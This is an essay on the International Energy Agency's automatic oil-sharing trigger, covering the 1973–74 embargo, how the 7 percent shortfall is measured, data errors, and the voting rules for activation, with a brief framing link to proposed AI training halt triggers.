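# Why the IEA oil-sharing trigger was never activated, and what that means for AI halt triggers

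## The 1974 oil-sharing system and why it was meant to be automatic

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is a Paris-based organisation of oil-importing industrial countries. Sixteen governments founded it in November 1974, a year after an Arab oil embargo for which they had no common plan. Their founding treaty, the Agreement on an International Energy Program (the IEP Agreement), contains an emergency system. If the members together lose 7 percent of their oil supplies, or can reasonably expect to, each must cut its consumption and share the available oil with the others. Unusually, these obligations begin without a vote, unless governments vote to stop them.

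The system has never been used in the more than fifty years since it was created. Members have instead responded to oil crises with measures they agreed on at the time. This history is relevant to artificial intelligence because some proposals for controlling it would also set a condition in advance and oblige developers or states to stop training a model as soon as that condition is met.

### The embargo of 1973–74

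In October 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, a group of Arab producers began to cut their output from about 20.8 million barrels per day (mb/d) to about 15.8 mb/d, and planned further cuts each month until they achieved their aims. Saudi Arabia and Libya stopped virtually all deliveries to the United States, and the embargo extended to Denmark, the Netherlands, Portugal, Rhodesia and South Africa, while "friendly" countries could expect their usual volumes. The reference price of crude oil rose from $2.59 a barrel to $11.65 on 1 January 1974. These figures come from the first volume of *The History of the International Energy Agency* (1994), which the agency commissioned and which Richard Scott, its chief legal counsel for most of two decades, wrote.

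The European Commission called for an oil-sharing mechanism to help the Netherlands, but members of the European Community restricted oil exports instead, even though this damaged their own common market. Schramm (2023), in *The Neglected Integration Crisis*, attributes most of the fourfold price rise to this kind of uncoordinated behaviour by governments. Hellema, Wiebes and Witte, in their study of the Netherlands during the crisis, report that within two months it was clear that oil was still reaching Rotterdam despite the embargo. A targeted country could evidently keep getting oil while the price rose for everybody. The IEA's founders nevertheless based their trigger on lost supply and left out price.

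The international oil companies did whatever sharing took place in 1973–74. They divided the available supply among their affiliates and customers roughly in proportion to consumption, with poor information and under political pressure from both exporters and importers.

### Why the industrial countries did not act together

The industrial countries already had an organisation that could have run an oil-sharing system, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It even had a sharing plan, though only for its European members. In an emergency, ships and aircraft would get all their fuel. Of the remaining oil, 90 percent would go to countries in proportion to their normal consumption, and a committee would distribute the other 10 percent to countries in serious economic difficulty. The plan described the 90 percent share as automatic.

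The difficulty was in starting the plan, which required a unanimous decision of the OECD Council, where each of the 24 member countries had one vote. A country could abstain without blocking the others, but the decision then did not bind it, so a government with oil to spare could have avoided sharing it by abstaining. According to Scott, no government officially proposed starting the plan because unanimity was so plainly out of reach. For the same reason, an advisory body of fifteen oil companies, created for such an emergency, never met during the crisis. European countries held stocks equal to about 70 days of consumption, below the recommended 90, and did not coordinate their use.

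In a 1975 article that Scott quotes, Ulf Lantzke, the IEA's first executive director, gave a broader explanation than the voting rule. He wrote that governments trusted the flexibility of the oil market too much to agree on sharing, and that some may have feared offending the exporters, but he regarded lack of information as "the really decisive element". Removing the veto solves only part of this problem. It stops a lone government from blocking sharing, but does much less if most governments would rather rely on the market, a possibility that is relevant throughout the system's later history.

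### The bargain of November 1974

The United States led the effort to build a stronger system. Henry Kissinger, its secretary of state, proposed a joint body of consumer countries in a London speech on 12 December 1973. Thirteen countries met in Washington the following February, and all but France backed a common programme. Negotiators worked out the details in Brussels between March and November 1974, for most of that time under the Belgian diplomat Etienne Davignon. The new agency would be part of the OECD, so it too needed the OECD Council's consent. France could have vetoed it but abstained, as did Finland and Greece. Sixteen countries signed the IEP Agreement on 18 November.

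The emergency system in the treaty has three parts, which depend on one another.

The system starts with emergency reserves, which members must build before any crisis. The current text of the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2018) requires each country to hold enough to sustain its consumption for at least 60 days without net oil imports, and then to raise that to 90 days. The Governing Board, the IEA's body of member governments, set 1 January 1980 as the date for the higher level, and the IEA's *Oil Security Policy* still lists 90 days of net imports as the requirement. Spare production capacity or the ability to switch to other fuels could also count towards the total, but members have relied on oil stocks alone.

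Demand restraint means short-term government measures to reduce oil consumption in an emergency, such as lower speed limits, restrictions on weekend driving, cooler buildings and fuel rationing. Every member must keep a programme of these measures ready. The treaty sets the size of the cut, and each government chooses how to achieve it. The IEA pursues long-term energy saving separately, and the emergency cuts must come on top of any efficiency a country has already achieved.

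Allocation is the sharing of oil among members. While the system is active, each member has a supply right, an amount of oil that depends on its permitted consumption and on how much it should be drawing from its reserves. A country with more oil than its supply right has an allocation obligation and must pass the excess to others, while a country with less has an allocation right and receives oil. Time's *A promising development on the energy front*, written during the talks, gave a simple example. If Canada and Norway could meet all their oil needs and the other members only 90 percent of theirs, the two would share until everyone could meet the same percentage. The final formula is more complicated, but under it, too, a member gives up the right to decide alone how much of its own oil it will use in an emergency.

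Countries with very different positions could accept this because each got something. Thomas Enders, who oversaw the negotiations for Washington, described the exchange to a Senate committee in February 1975 (*The International Energy Program and U.S. Obligations*). He explained that producers such as the United States and Canada would cut consumption by the same percentage as everyone else, while Japan and much of Europe, which imported most of their oil, would pay more of the cost of stockpiling. The promise of shared oil would also make those importers more willing to use their reserves instead of hoarding them. The United States gained protection against another embargo aimed at it alone, and Enders expected that it would have to share its domestic production only in the most extreme emergency.

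Davignon compared the system to "a sort of insurance policy against supply difficulties which might occur", in a passage reproduced in the second volume of the IEA history (1994). The comparison is a good one. Members hold stocks in quiet years as a kind of premium, and a single country under embargo has to absorb the first 7 percent of its loss, like a deductible, before the others owe it anything. But Davignon added that governments would control the pooled oil and that the system rested on their political responsibility. Unlike ordinary policyholders, the members insure one another, so the governments that owe oil would have to supply it during an oil crisis of their own.

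### Who does what

The Governing Board, made up of ministers or senior officials from each member government, is the agency's highest authority and can make decisions that bind the members. Votes are weighted largely by oil consumption, but Scott notes that members normally decide by consensus and rarely ask for a formal vote, even on budgets.

The Secretariat is the permanent staff of international civil servants under the executive director, about 125 people in 1980. They gather the oil data and make the finding, the formal determination that supplies have fallen, or soon will fall, far enough to start the emergency measures. Giving this power to civil servants was the most original feature of the design.

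The Standing Group on Emergency Questions is a committee of all the members. In normal times, it checks whether each country holds its reserves and has a workable restraint programme, and it reviews how well the measures perform in a crisis. It reports to the Governing Board, which can make recommendations to countries that fall short.

Oil companies have no vote, but the system cannot run without them. They supply much of the data, the Secretariat must consult them before it makes a finding, and they would do most of the redirecting of oil. In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the International Energy Review Group Working Group*, a confidential report to senior American officials in September 1974, Enders wrote that the large American companies had responded well to the plan and believed it would get them out of the middle of disputes between importing countries over who should get oil.

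### What the founders meant by "automatic"

According to the same memorandum's entry on "Automaticity", no political decision would be necessary to start the programme. Enders called the need for one "a fatal weakness of earlier emergency planning". The founders removed that weakness by having the Secretariat, rather than governments, determine whether supplies had fallen far enough, and by reversing the default. Under the OECD plan, oil was shared only if every government agreed. Under the IEP Agreement, the Secretariat's finding leads to activation unless a very strong majority of governments decides against it, so no single country, not even the United States, can stop the process alone.

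The negotiators wanted the system to be automatic for several reasons. Scott stresses that the Secretariat was to be able to act even when political pressure kept governments from acting promptly. To save time, the negotiators also looked for a way to avoid going back to each national parliament in every emergency. Rules agreed in advance would also spare allies a repeat of the quarrels of 1973 and discourage the panic buying that had driven up prices.

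The system was also meant to deter supply cuts. Enders told the senators that by showing their determination to face a cut together, the members made one less likely. That argument depends on automaticity, since an exporter who expects the importers to spend weeks arguing has little reason to hold back. It also makes the system's record hard to interpret, because the trigger would go unused if deterrence worked. The second volume of the IEA history raises the possibility of such an effect but concedes that nobody can verify it empirically.

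The people closest to the system always qualified the word "automatic". Enders called it "highly automatic". Scott, in *Role of the IEA in World Energy Supplies* (1980), called it "more or less automatic", and the second volume of the IEA history calls it "not altogether automatic". Somebody has to judge how large an expected loss will be and whether it is the kind the founders had in mind, and the Governing Board makes the final decision.

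National law also limited how automatic the system could be. During the negotiations, Britain, Ireland and Canada would have preferred a memorandum of understanding that was only morally binding, and Japan sought a form of agreement that would not need its parliament's approval. The United States wanted a firm agreement, but at first it applied the treaty only as far as existing American law allowed, while Enders asked Congress for powers to restrain demand and make oil companies carry out the sharing. Congress passed a law to provide these powers in December 1975. The obligation to share oil could begin without a political decision in Paris, but carrying it out still depended on earlier political decisions in each country to give officials the means to do so.

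### Half a century without activation

The crises since 1974, and what members did about each of them, fit in a short list:

- 1979–1981, revolution in Iran and then war between Iran and Iraq: a joint pledge to cut oil imports by about 2 mb/d, followed by national import ceilings.
- 1990–1991, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: stock releases and demand restraint under a plan of 11 January 1991.
- 2005, Hurricane Katrina: a joint stock release.
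- 2011, civil war in Libya: a joint stock release.
- 2022, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine: two joint stock releases.
- 2026, closure of the Strait of Hormuz: a joint stock release.

In this list, governments repeatedly used two of the system's three parts, reserves and demand restraint, but each time they chose to do so for that occasion. The list includes no use of the third part, mandatory allocation.

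The trigger may never have been activated because its condition was never met. Or the condition may have been met at least once, and governments found a way to avoid acting on it. That would mean the automatic start failed to do the one thing its designers wanted from it.

The published accounts support both. Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA marks 25th anniversary with expanded role* (1999) stated that no loss up to then had been large enough to trigger the system, although it wrongly gave the threshold as 7 percent of global supply. The treaty measures the loss against the members' own consumption. Scott puts the group's shortfall in early 1979 at about half the level required. The treaty also provides for a single member that loses more than 7 percent when the group does not, and the second volume of the IEA history acknowledges that such losses did occur. Sweden formally asked the agency to act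 in 1979. According to the history, members found other solutions case by case, "despite the presence of the formal conditions necessary to activate the Sharing System".

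## How the 7 percent shortfall is measured

To determine whether the trigger condition has been met, the IEA compares the oil its members normally use with the oil they can still get. The treaty defines normal use quite precisely, but the available supply is partly a forecast, which the Secretariat has to make early in a crisis, when the data are least reliable.

### The thresholds in the treaty

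The *Agreement on an International Energy Program* sets two thresholds for the group as a whole and one for individual countries. Under Article 13, the general trigger applies when the group's daily oil supplies fall by at least 7 percent of its average daily consumption over a reference year. Every member must then cut its own consumption by 7 percent. Under Article 14, the required cut rises to 10 percent if the group loses at least 12 percent. The selective trigger, in Article 17, applies to a member that loses more than 7 percent. It also covers a major region of a country if that region's oil market is poorly connected to the rest.

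The selective trigger is slightly stricter than the general one. The general trigger requires only a loss of supply to the group, while the selective trigger also requires that the loss reduce a single country's consumption by more than 7 percent. On a literal reading, a government that replaced the lost supply from its stocks would not qualify.

The reference year, which the treaty calls the base period, is the most recent four quarters, after allowing one quarter to collect the data. For a crisis in January 1979, this would be October 1977 to September 1978. Using a whole year evens out the seasons, so it can understate a winter shortage. Suppose that members consume 40 mb/d on average but need 43 in winter, and that a winter disruption leaves them with 38. They are short by 5 mb/d, almost 12 percent of their needs, but the treaty's measure shows a loss of only 2 mb/d, or 5 percent. Economic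 growth can also make the measure understate a shortage, because last year's consumption is lower than this year's needs. The drafters knew about these problems and told the Standing Group on Emergency Questions to report on growth, seasons and business cycles by April 1975. The IEA's later procedures allow some adjustment of the base period.

Once emergency measures are in force, the base period stays fixed. Otherwise, the reduced consumption of a long crisis would gradually lower the baseline, and the measured loss would shrink while the shortage continued. This can still happen before activation, because the base period keeps moving forward while a crisis stays below the threshold.

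The trigger also applies if the group "can reasonably be expected to sustain" a large enough reduction. Counting expected losses makes sense because oil spends weeks at sea, so importers can see a shortage coming while tankers that left before the disruption are still arriving. But the article does not specify how likely the loss must be, how soon it must come or how long it must last. Two analysts who agree on the losses so far could still disagree about whether the group has met the condition.

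Neither the treaty nor the account of the trigger in the second volume of the IEA history explains why the threshold is 7 percent. Members must cut their consumption by the same 7 percent, so these cuts alone would cover a loss of exactly that size, and members would need their reserves only for larger losses. The founders may therefore have chosen a saving that they thought every government could make at short notice. That is an inference from the arithmetic, and the figure could just as well have been a compromise between negotiators.

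### Where the numbers come from

The IEA's operating handbook, the *Emergency Management Manual*, turns the general trigger into a formula:

**(normal supplies − disrupted supplies) ÷ normal supplies ≥ 7 percent**

"Normal supplies" are the group's consumption in the base period. Governments report the figures every month in ordinary statistical returns, so calculating normal supplies is mostly routine.

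"Disrupted supplies" are harder to establish. The best source is a pair of emergency surveys. Oil companies that cooperate with the IEA fill in Questionnaire A, and governments fill in Questionnaire B, which adds the companies that do not report directly. Both cover production, imports, exports and stocks, including oil at sea, for the current month, the two before it and the two after it, so even the best data are partly a forecast. According to *Unresolved Issues Remain Concerning U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency* (1981), a review by the General Accounting Office, the auditor of the US Congress, 47 companies then took part and handled about 80 percent of members' supplies.

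These surveys do not run in normal times. The executive director has to request them, as happened in 1979 and 1990, and companies and governments need time to reply. Until they do, the Secretariat works out disrupted supplies in a cruder way. It takes the latest quarterly forecast of what the group would have received without the crisis, and reduces it by the same percentage as the world's supplies:

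**disrupted supplies = forecast group supplies × (1 − net world loss ÷ forecast world supplies)**

The second volume of the IEA history, which describes the procedure as it stood in 1994, acknowledges that two of these numbers require judgement. The table shows what each step depends on.

| Step | Basis | Mechanical or judged? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal supplies | Government statistics for the base period | Mechanical |
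| Forecast supplies without the crisis | Quarterly forecast, using data that companies and governments volunteer | Judged |
| Net loss of world supplies | Secretariat's estimate, using information from governments, diplomats and the oil industry | Judged |
| Group's part of the loss | Same percentage as the world's loss | Mechanical, but an assumption |
| Comparison with 7 percent | Formula | Mechanical |

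The world loss is a net figure, so the Secretariat has to estimate how much of the missing oil other producers will replace. That depends on their spare capacity and their willingness to use it. Because this is partly a political question, the Secretariat also uses diplomatic reports, although the founders wanted to keep the calculation technical.

The proportionality assumption is reasonable when nobody knows where the remaining tankers will go, but it can be wrong in either direction. Members might lose less than their share by outbidding poorer countries, or more if an exporter cuts them off and sells to everyone else. Either error would go undetected in the early estimate and show up only later, in the responses to Questionnaires A and B.

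The calculated shortfall can also be smaller than the share of imports lost. Before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, IEA members bought 11.4 percent of their imported oil from the two countries, and an embargo then stopped the exports of both. According to the same volume, neither the group nor any single member had a shortfall of 7 percent. The formula compares the loss with total consumption, including oil that members produce themselves, and deducts whatever other exporters make up.

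A loss of 7 percent must also have a qualifying cause and be expected to last. In a letter to national delegations on 2 June 1980, Lantzke wrote that the founders had intended the system to cover cases such as export cuts with political or economic motives, and losses from war or major natural disasters. It was not meant to cover ordinary market fluctuations, the industry's routine operating difficulties, strikes, or shortages likely to end soon as supplies resumed. The manual adopted this letter as guidance for the Secretariat. The letter's categories leave room for argument, since a revolution can stop oil production partly through strikes, as Iran's did in 1978. Because short crises are excluded, an optimistic forecast can also prevent a finding even after the loss has passed 7 percent.

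In February 1995, the Governing Board also decided that when the Secretariat reports on whether a disruption has reached the threshold, it should give "full consideration" to any stock releases and savings that members may be planning. The decision does not explicitly tell the Secretariat to subtract these amounts. If the Secretariat did subtract them, a loss of 3.2 mb/d for a group that normally uses 40 mb/d would be 8 percent before a stock release of 0.6 mb/d and 6.5 percent after it. The members' voluntary response could then keep the mandatory system from starting, although the amount of oil lost abroad would be the same.

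### A worked example

Consumption of 40 mb/d is a realistic figure for IEA members in the late 1970s, since the Governing Board treated an expected shortfall of 2 mb/d in March 1979 as about 5 percent of their consumption. At 40 mb/d, the group reaches the 7 percent threshold when it loses 2.8 mb/d, which leaves supplies of 37.2 mb/d. It reaches the 12 percent threshold when it loses 4.8 mb/d.

Suppose the latest forecast before the crisis put supplies at 40 mb/d for the group and 60 mb/d for the world. A war removes 5 mb/d, and the Secretariat expects other producers to replace 1.25 mb/d of it. The net loss is 3.75 mb/d, or 6.25 percent of world supplies. Applying the same percentage loss to the group leaves it with 37.5 mb/d, 2.5 mb/d below normal. The loss is under 7 percent, so the Secretariat makes no finding.

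The result depends heavily on the forecast of what the group would have received without the war. The next table shows the result with that forecast raised and lowered by 1 mb/d and all other inputs unchanged.

| Forecast group supplies (mb/d) | Disrupted supplies (mb/d) | Measured loss (mb/d) | Share of normal supplies | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 36.6 | 3.4 | 8.6% | Yes |
| 40 | 37.5 | 2.5 | 6.3% | No |
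| 41 | 38.4 | 1.6 | 3.9% | No |

Although every row assumes the same war, an error of 1 mb/d, or 2.5 percent, in the forecast moves the result by more than two percentage points and can decide whether the treaty's obligations begin. An even smaller error about spare capacity could also decide this. If other producers replaced only 0.75 mb/d instead of 1.25, the measured loss in the middle row would rise to 7.1 percent, above the threshold. The Secretariat would have to choose values for the same inputs to judge how close the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz came to the threshold.

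The example also shows that precision matters most when the loss is close to the threshold. If the loss were 16 percent, an error of two or three points would not change whether it reached the threshold. The IEA's fourth test of the sharing system, in 1983, simulated a loss of that size. In the scenario described in GAO's *Assessment of U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency's Fourth Test* (1983), a partial blockage of the Strait of Hormuz and sabotage in Nigeria cut members' supply by 4.9 mb/d, and the organisers assumed that governments agreed politically. The exercise was useful practice in allocating oil, but because the loss was more than twice the threshold, it gave the Secretariat no practice in the borderline judgement that a real crisis was more likely to require.

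### How good the data were

Errors as large as the one in the example have occurred. In 1981, GAO reported on an internal IEA analysis of monthly data from March 1979 to April 1980, which covered much of the Iranian crisis. The forecasts of available oil were consistently too high, by 0.3 to 9.5 percent, and by 4.2 percent on average. For a group using 40 mb/d, the average error would be about 1.7 mb/d, more than half of the loss needed to reach the threshold.

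If forecasts overstate the oil that members will receive, they understate the loss and make a finding less likely. Overall, the forecasts in those months tended to make the situation look better than it was. However, a group of specialists that the IEA had set up to investigate the data found that smaller companies tended to underestimate their future supplies during shortages.

In October 1979, the IEA described the error rates as "too large to allow meaningful reallocations in an emergency". It later called margins of 2 to 3 percent acceptable. Those margins may be good enough for deciding which country should send oil to which, since later shipments can correct a mistake, but they are less reassuring for a yes-or-no decision at 7 percent. An error of 2 to 3 percent on 40 mb/d is 0.8 to 1.2 mb/d, about the size of the error in the example.

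Many of the errors in the data had mundane causes. Some national offices had too few trained staff, and agencies within the same country used different definitions. Oil changed destination during a voyage, or one country recorded an export weeks before another recorded the import. Some national surveys missed companies outside the oil industry that imported oil products for their own use. The IEA responded by recruiting more reporting companies, collecting more information on oil at sea and issuing clearer instructions, but its officials admitted that they could never remove every error.

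GAO's *Status of U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency's Emergency Sharing System* (1985) found that poor data could still delay activation and distort the allocation of oil. The countries that traded the most oil had the largest discrepancies, and most of the big ones involved the United States, Norway, Britain and Canada. Some were differences in timing that cancelled out over the following months. Others came from double counting or from inconsistent conversion of different kinds of oil into a common unit. The Secretariat could see that two countries' figures did not match, but finding out why often required checking individual cargoes, which it depended on governments to do. During the 1983 test, the US Department of Energy declined to coordinate this work and did not tell American companies about the discrepancies. It reasoned that the data were commercially confidential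 and that the companies should handle the matter themselves.

The known data problems may have contributed to the system's disuse. GAO's 1981 report suggested that they might make the IEA reluctant to activate the system except in a clear and severe shortage. This is plausible, because officials who know their figures could be wrong by several percent have good reason to wait for a loss well above 7 percent. But GAO offered this as a possibility and did not identify a case in which better data would have led to a finding of a 7 percent shortfall.

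In December 1981, the IEA's Governing Board also introduced Questionnaire C, a monthly survey meant to give early warning of a crisis without activating the emergency surveys. Each survey covered three months, the last of which was a forecast. Members supplied the data for more than a decade, but the figures were never accurate or consistent enough, and several attempts to improve them failed. The Governing Board abandoned the survey in December 1993.

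Questionnaires A and B had a better record. The second volume of the IEA history calls them "quite successful" in the Gulf crisis of 1990–91. The agency was judging its own work, and the shortfall stayed below the threshold, but the result suggests that companies and governments provide better data once an emergency gives them a reason to. Detecting a shortage in advance is harder. After Questionnaire C ended, the IEA still had its quarterly forecast and its monthly *Oil Market Report*, but no dependable regular survey designed to detect a coming shortage, even though the treaty allows the Secretariat to act on an expected loss.

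### Would price have been a better trigger?

A more basic objection is that the 7 percent test measures the wrong thing, even with good data. Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA's Weakening System* (1997), an editorial in an industry magazine, argued that a working market does not produce isolated shortages. A buyer who loses one supplier bids for oil from another, which raises the price for everyone. The higher price reduces consumption and attracts extra supplies. A costly disruption could therefore pass without a shortfall close to 7 percent in any one place. The editorial concluded that the IEA might never start sharing in any reasonably imaginable emergency. It urged the agency to abandon sharing and release stocks in response to market signals.

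The argument is strong for the selective trigger. Oil reached Rotterdam during the 1973 embargo because traders could redirect it. Sweden's shortfall in 1979 had several causes, including a harsh winter, lower deliveries from the Soviet Union and the government's own price controls. GAO reported that the Secretariat thought the situation would correct itself if Sweden took certain steps, including raising its price ceilings so that companies would find it worthwhile to sell there. A country is most likely to run short alone when its rules, finances or transport links prevent it from competing for oil. Otherwise, the market spreads the loss before any one country's shortfall reaches 7 percent.

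The argument is weaker for the group as a whole, because bidding only moves oil between buyers and cannot replace barrels that nobody produced. If world supplies fall by 10 percent and no producer fills the gap, consumers together must use less or draw on stocks. The formula would still register this loss, because it compares supplies with consumption before the crisis. Members could maintain their supplies by outbidding the rest of the world, but the early estimate allows for this by assigning them a proportionate share of the loss. Extra output from other producers would also reduce the measured loss, but it would reduce the physical shortage too.

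The objection does identify a serious gap, however, because economic damage need not be proportional to the oil lost. By GAO's figures, world oil prices rose by 160 percent in the Iranian crisis of 1979 without a shortage of 7 percent. For a rough comparison, the US Department of Energy used a model in the 1983 test to estimate how far the price would have to rise to reduce American consumption by 2.4 mb/d, or about 15 percent. It estimated a rise from $38 to $98 a barrel, or 158 percent. In 1979, prices rose by about as much with an expected shortfall of around 5 percent. The two cases differ in many ways, and one exists only in a model, but an important difference is that the department assumed nobody would build up substantial stocks. Such buying is a key factor in price spirals, as GAO noted in criticising this assumption, so fear of a shortage can do much of the damage of a real one.

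In a pamphlet on emergency response, the IEA (2011) explained that it does not use prices because they can rise for reasons other than a shortage, and because a joint response is meant to offset a physical shortage, "not react to price movements". The pamphlet concerns voluntary joint action, but the first reason applies even more strongly to the treaty's mandatory measures. A price trigger could force every member to cut its consumption by 7 percent because of an economic boom, panic buying, or a price increase by exporters who were still delivering all the oil that buyers wanted. Governments would also have to agree on which price to use and how large a rise should count. Before the 1983 test, they and the oil companies could not agree even on the narrower question of how to price the oil they would exchange, and left prices out of the simulated international allocation.

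The second part of the reasoning fits the IEA's earlier conduct less well. In December 1980, after the Iran-Iraq war had cut supplies again, ministers agreed to "remove serious potential market pressures which unnecessarily lead to higher prices". The second volume of the IEA history states openly that members wanted to influence prices by changing supply. So governments were willing to react to prices as long as they could choose when and how.

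Whether price or lost volume is the better measure depends on the action it triggers. Releasing stocks adds oil to the market and can calm buyers, so a sharp price rise is at least a reason to consider it. Mandatory sharing decides which countries get the remaining oil, so lost volume is the more natural test. A price trigger in the original treaty would probably have started the sharing system in 1979, and governments would have had to divide up oil that most of them could still buy, though at a much higher price.

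## How a finding becomes an obligation

A 7 percent shortfall obliges members to cut consumption or share oil only after the Secretariat formally finds that the shortfall exists or is coming. Governments then have a few days to stop the process. Articles 19 to 24 of the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* set out who does what and by when.

### The finding

Under Article 19, the Secretariat "shall make a finding" when supplies have fallen by one of the treaty's thresholds or can reasonably be expected to. "Shall" means that, on paper, the staff have no choice once either condition is met. They must also calculate the loss for the group and for each member, and report on the nature of the reduction.

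The founders wanted the finding to be a technical decision, so they gave it to civil servants to keep politics out. Scott wrote in 1980 that the staff worked independently of their own governments and answered only to the Governing Board and the agency's other bodies. That independence protects them from pressure by any one country, but less from pressure by the members as a whole, since the Board appoints the executive director.

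Governments and oil companies can also give their views before a finding is made. The Secretariat must keep the Management Committee, which consists of senior officials from every member, informed of its deliberations. It must also ask oil companies about the situation and about "the appropriateness of the measures to be taken", so a company could agree that supplies were down by 8 percent and still advise against sharing. The committee and the companies can argue against a finding but cannot veto it.

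Every step after the finding has a time limit, but Article 19 sets no deadline for the finding itself. The Secretariat can therefore wait for better data or for a clearer view of what other producers will do.

### From finding to obligation in 23 days

Suppose the Secretariat reports a finding on 1 March. If everyone uses all the time that Article 19 allows, the process runs as follows.

| Latest date | Step | Can governments stop the process? |
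|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Secretariat reports its finding | No |
| 3 March | Management Committee meets to check the data | No |
| 5 March | Committee reports its members' views to the Governing Board | No |
| 7 March | Governing Board meets to review the finding | Yes, by special majority within 48 hours |
| 9 March | Time for objections runs out and activation stands | Only by voting to end the measures |
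| 24 March | Every member must have the measures in place | Only by voting to end the measures |

The steps add up to 23 days after the finding. The second volume of the IEA history gives the total as 24, probably because it counts the day of the finding. It calls this the worst case and says the Secretariat, companies and governments would probably start redirecting oil informally before the deadline. If the finding was prompt, the measures could be in force before the shortage reached members' ports.

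The same governments sit on the Management Committee and the Governing Board, but the two bodies' reviews have different purposes. The Committee checks whether the figures are accurate and passes on any views about how to handle the emergency. The Board can reject the measures, activate only part of them or set a different time limit, which could mean acting sooner or postponing the cuts.

If the loss meets more than one condition, the Board must vote on each separately, first on the 12 percent threshold, then on the 7 percent threshold, and then on each country that has lost more than 7 percent. Governments that thought a 10 percent cut in consumption too severe could therefore reject it and leave the 7 percent cut in place.

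The timetable's one weak point is that each deadline starts only when the previous step is complete, and the treaty does not say what happens if the committee fails to report or the Board fails to meet. Governments that caused either failure would be breaking their obligations, but they might still delay activation without winning a vote.

### Why inaction activates the system

The Board votes only on whether to stop, limit or reschedule the measures, so if governments do nothing, the obligations take effect.

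A government can therefore no longer avoid sharing by abstaining, as it could under the OECD plan. Objectors need a fixed number of the total votes, however many are cast, so an abstention helps the measures go ahead. An undecided government ends up with the same duties as one that supports sharing.

Each member has three general votes, plus further votes based on its oil consumption. The 2022 version of the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* lists 30 countries with 190 votes in total. The United States has 45, Japan 17, Germany 10, France 9, and Britain and Italy 8 each, while the smallest consumers have only their three general votes. Stopping group-wide measures requires a special majority of 114 votes (60 percent of the total), including 68 of the 90 general votes, so at least 23 countries must vote in favor.

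| Decision | Support needed | Smallest opposition that can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop group-wide measures after a finding | 23 countries with 114 votes | Four large consumers, or any eight countries |
| Stop sharing with a single country after a finding | 27 countries | Any four countries |
| Activate measures without a finding | 114 votes, including half of the general votes cast | Four large consumers |
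| Adopt emergency measures outside the treaty | Every country that votes | Any one country |

Blocking group-wide measures takes at least 23 countries with at least 114 votes between them. The United States would therefore need 22 others to join it, and the 20 members that belong to the European Union have too few countries and only 89 votes. Preventing a block is much easier. If the United States, Japan, Germany and France refuse to join one, the others have only 109 votes. Eight small countries could also prevent one, because only 22 countries would remain. The balance was similar in 1994, when, according to the IEA history, neither the United States nor the European Union could block activation alone. The European Union could prevent others from blocking it, and so could the United States with a few allies.

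The rule is even stricter when only one country is short of oil. Blocking then takes 27 of the 30 countries, and the extra votes for oil consumption do not count, so Luxembourg's vote is worth as much as America's. The country in trouble needs just three others on its side. This makes it very hard for the large consumers to abandon a small ally, as the European Community abandoned the Netherlands in 1973.

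These rules have changed little. Articles 19 to 24 read the same in the 2018 and 2022 versions of the treaty. Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst inzake een Internationaal Energieprogramma* (2022), an issue of the Dutch government's treaty series, reproduces the decisions that admitted new members from Finland in 1991 to Lithuania in 2021. Those decisions adjusted the voting weights and thresholds but did not change the activation procedure. As membership grew from 20 to 30 countries, the American share of the votes fell from 31 to 24 percent. The number of countries needed to block sharing with a single member rose from 17 to 27, so any four countries could always prevent a block. The present totals differ slightly from those in the table because of Latvia's accession in November 2024 and a separate arrangement for Norway.

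An ordinary majority can reverse a successful block at any time. Reversal takes the same 114 votes as the block, but it needs only half of the general votes cast instead of three-quarters of all members.

The Governing Board decides by consensus in practice, as Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA organization reflects autonomy, member consensus* also noted, so it is harder to know how the reversed vote would work. This habit could help activation, because the measures would go ahead unless members reached a consensus to block them. It could also discourage the Secretariat from making a finding that would divide the members and force a formal vote.

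### Going further, and stopping

The reversed vote applies only to the first stage of an emergency. Under Article 20, the Secretariat must make a second kind of finding when members' obligations to draw on their reserves have used up half of the required stocks, or soon will. The Management Committee then has five days to meet and propose further measures, such as deeper cuts in consumption, and the Governing Board has four more to meet and decide. The new measures take effect only if a special majority votes for them.

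A large disruption could take many months to reach this stage. Suppose a group using 40 mb/d loses 20 percent of its supply, or 8 mb/d. The mandatory 10 percent cut in consumption saves 4 mb/d, and reserves have to cover the other 4. If the required stocks equal 90 days of net imports at 25 mb/d, they total 2,250 million barrels, and half of that would last about nine months. Governments would have had plenty of time to negotiate by then, but they would be deciding when oil was scarcest, and the decision would depend on the kind of political agreement that Enders had called the "fatal weakness" of earlier plans.

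Stopping the measures works much like starting them. The Secretariat repeats the trigger calculation every month and makes a finding once the loss has fallen below the threshold or can reasonably be expected to. The committee and the Board have up to nine days to review the finding. The measures then end unless a special majority votes to keep all or some of them. The Secretariat's finding therefore takes effect by default in both cases, and a minority of governments cannot prolong the emergency just because sharing benefits them.

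Governments can also end the measures at any time without a finding, but only by special majority. For group-wide measures, this again means 23 countries with 114 votes. An ordinary majority can start the measures without the Secretariat but needs it to end them. The founders seem to have worried more about governments ending sharing too early than too late.

### The letter of 2 June 1980

The treaty's thresholds apply "whenever" supplies fall far enough, and no provision makes the duty to share depend on the cause. In 1980, the year after Sweden requested activation, the Governing Board asked Lantzke which cases the system was meant to cover. In his letter of 2 June, he included causes such as war or a political embargo, but excluded strikes, market fluctuations and interruptions that would soon end.

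The word "shall" therefore applies only after the staff have also determined what caused the loss and how long it will last, and there is no numerical test for either.

Production cuts can also be hard to classify. If an exporter cuts production while prices are falling, it may be deliberately withholding oil for economic reasons, which counts, or adjusting to weak demand, which does not. The letter also has no rule for combining causes. If a war removes 5 percent of members' supplies and an unrelated strike removes another 3 percent, the total is above the threshold, but the part that clearly qualifies is below it.

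The exclusion of short disruptions is easier to defend. Activation can take 23 days, so measures against a three-week shortage could come into force as it ended. But the letter leaves "shortly" undefined and adds a second forecast to the one already in the treaty. In the first weeks of a war or an embargo, when early action would be most useful, there will often be some reason to hope for a quick settlement.

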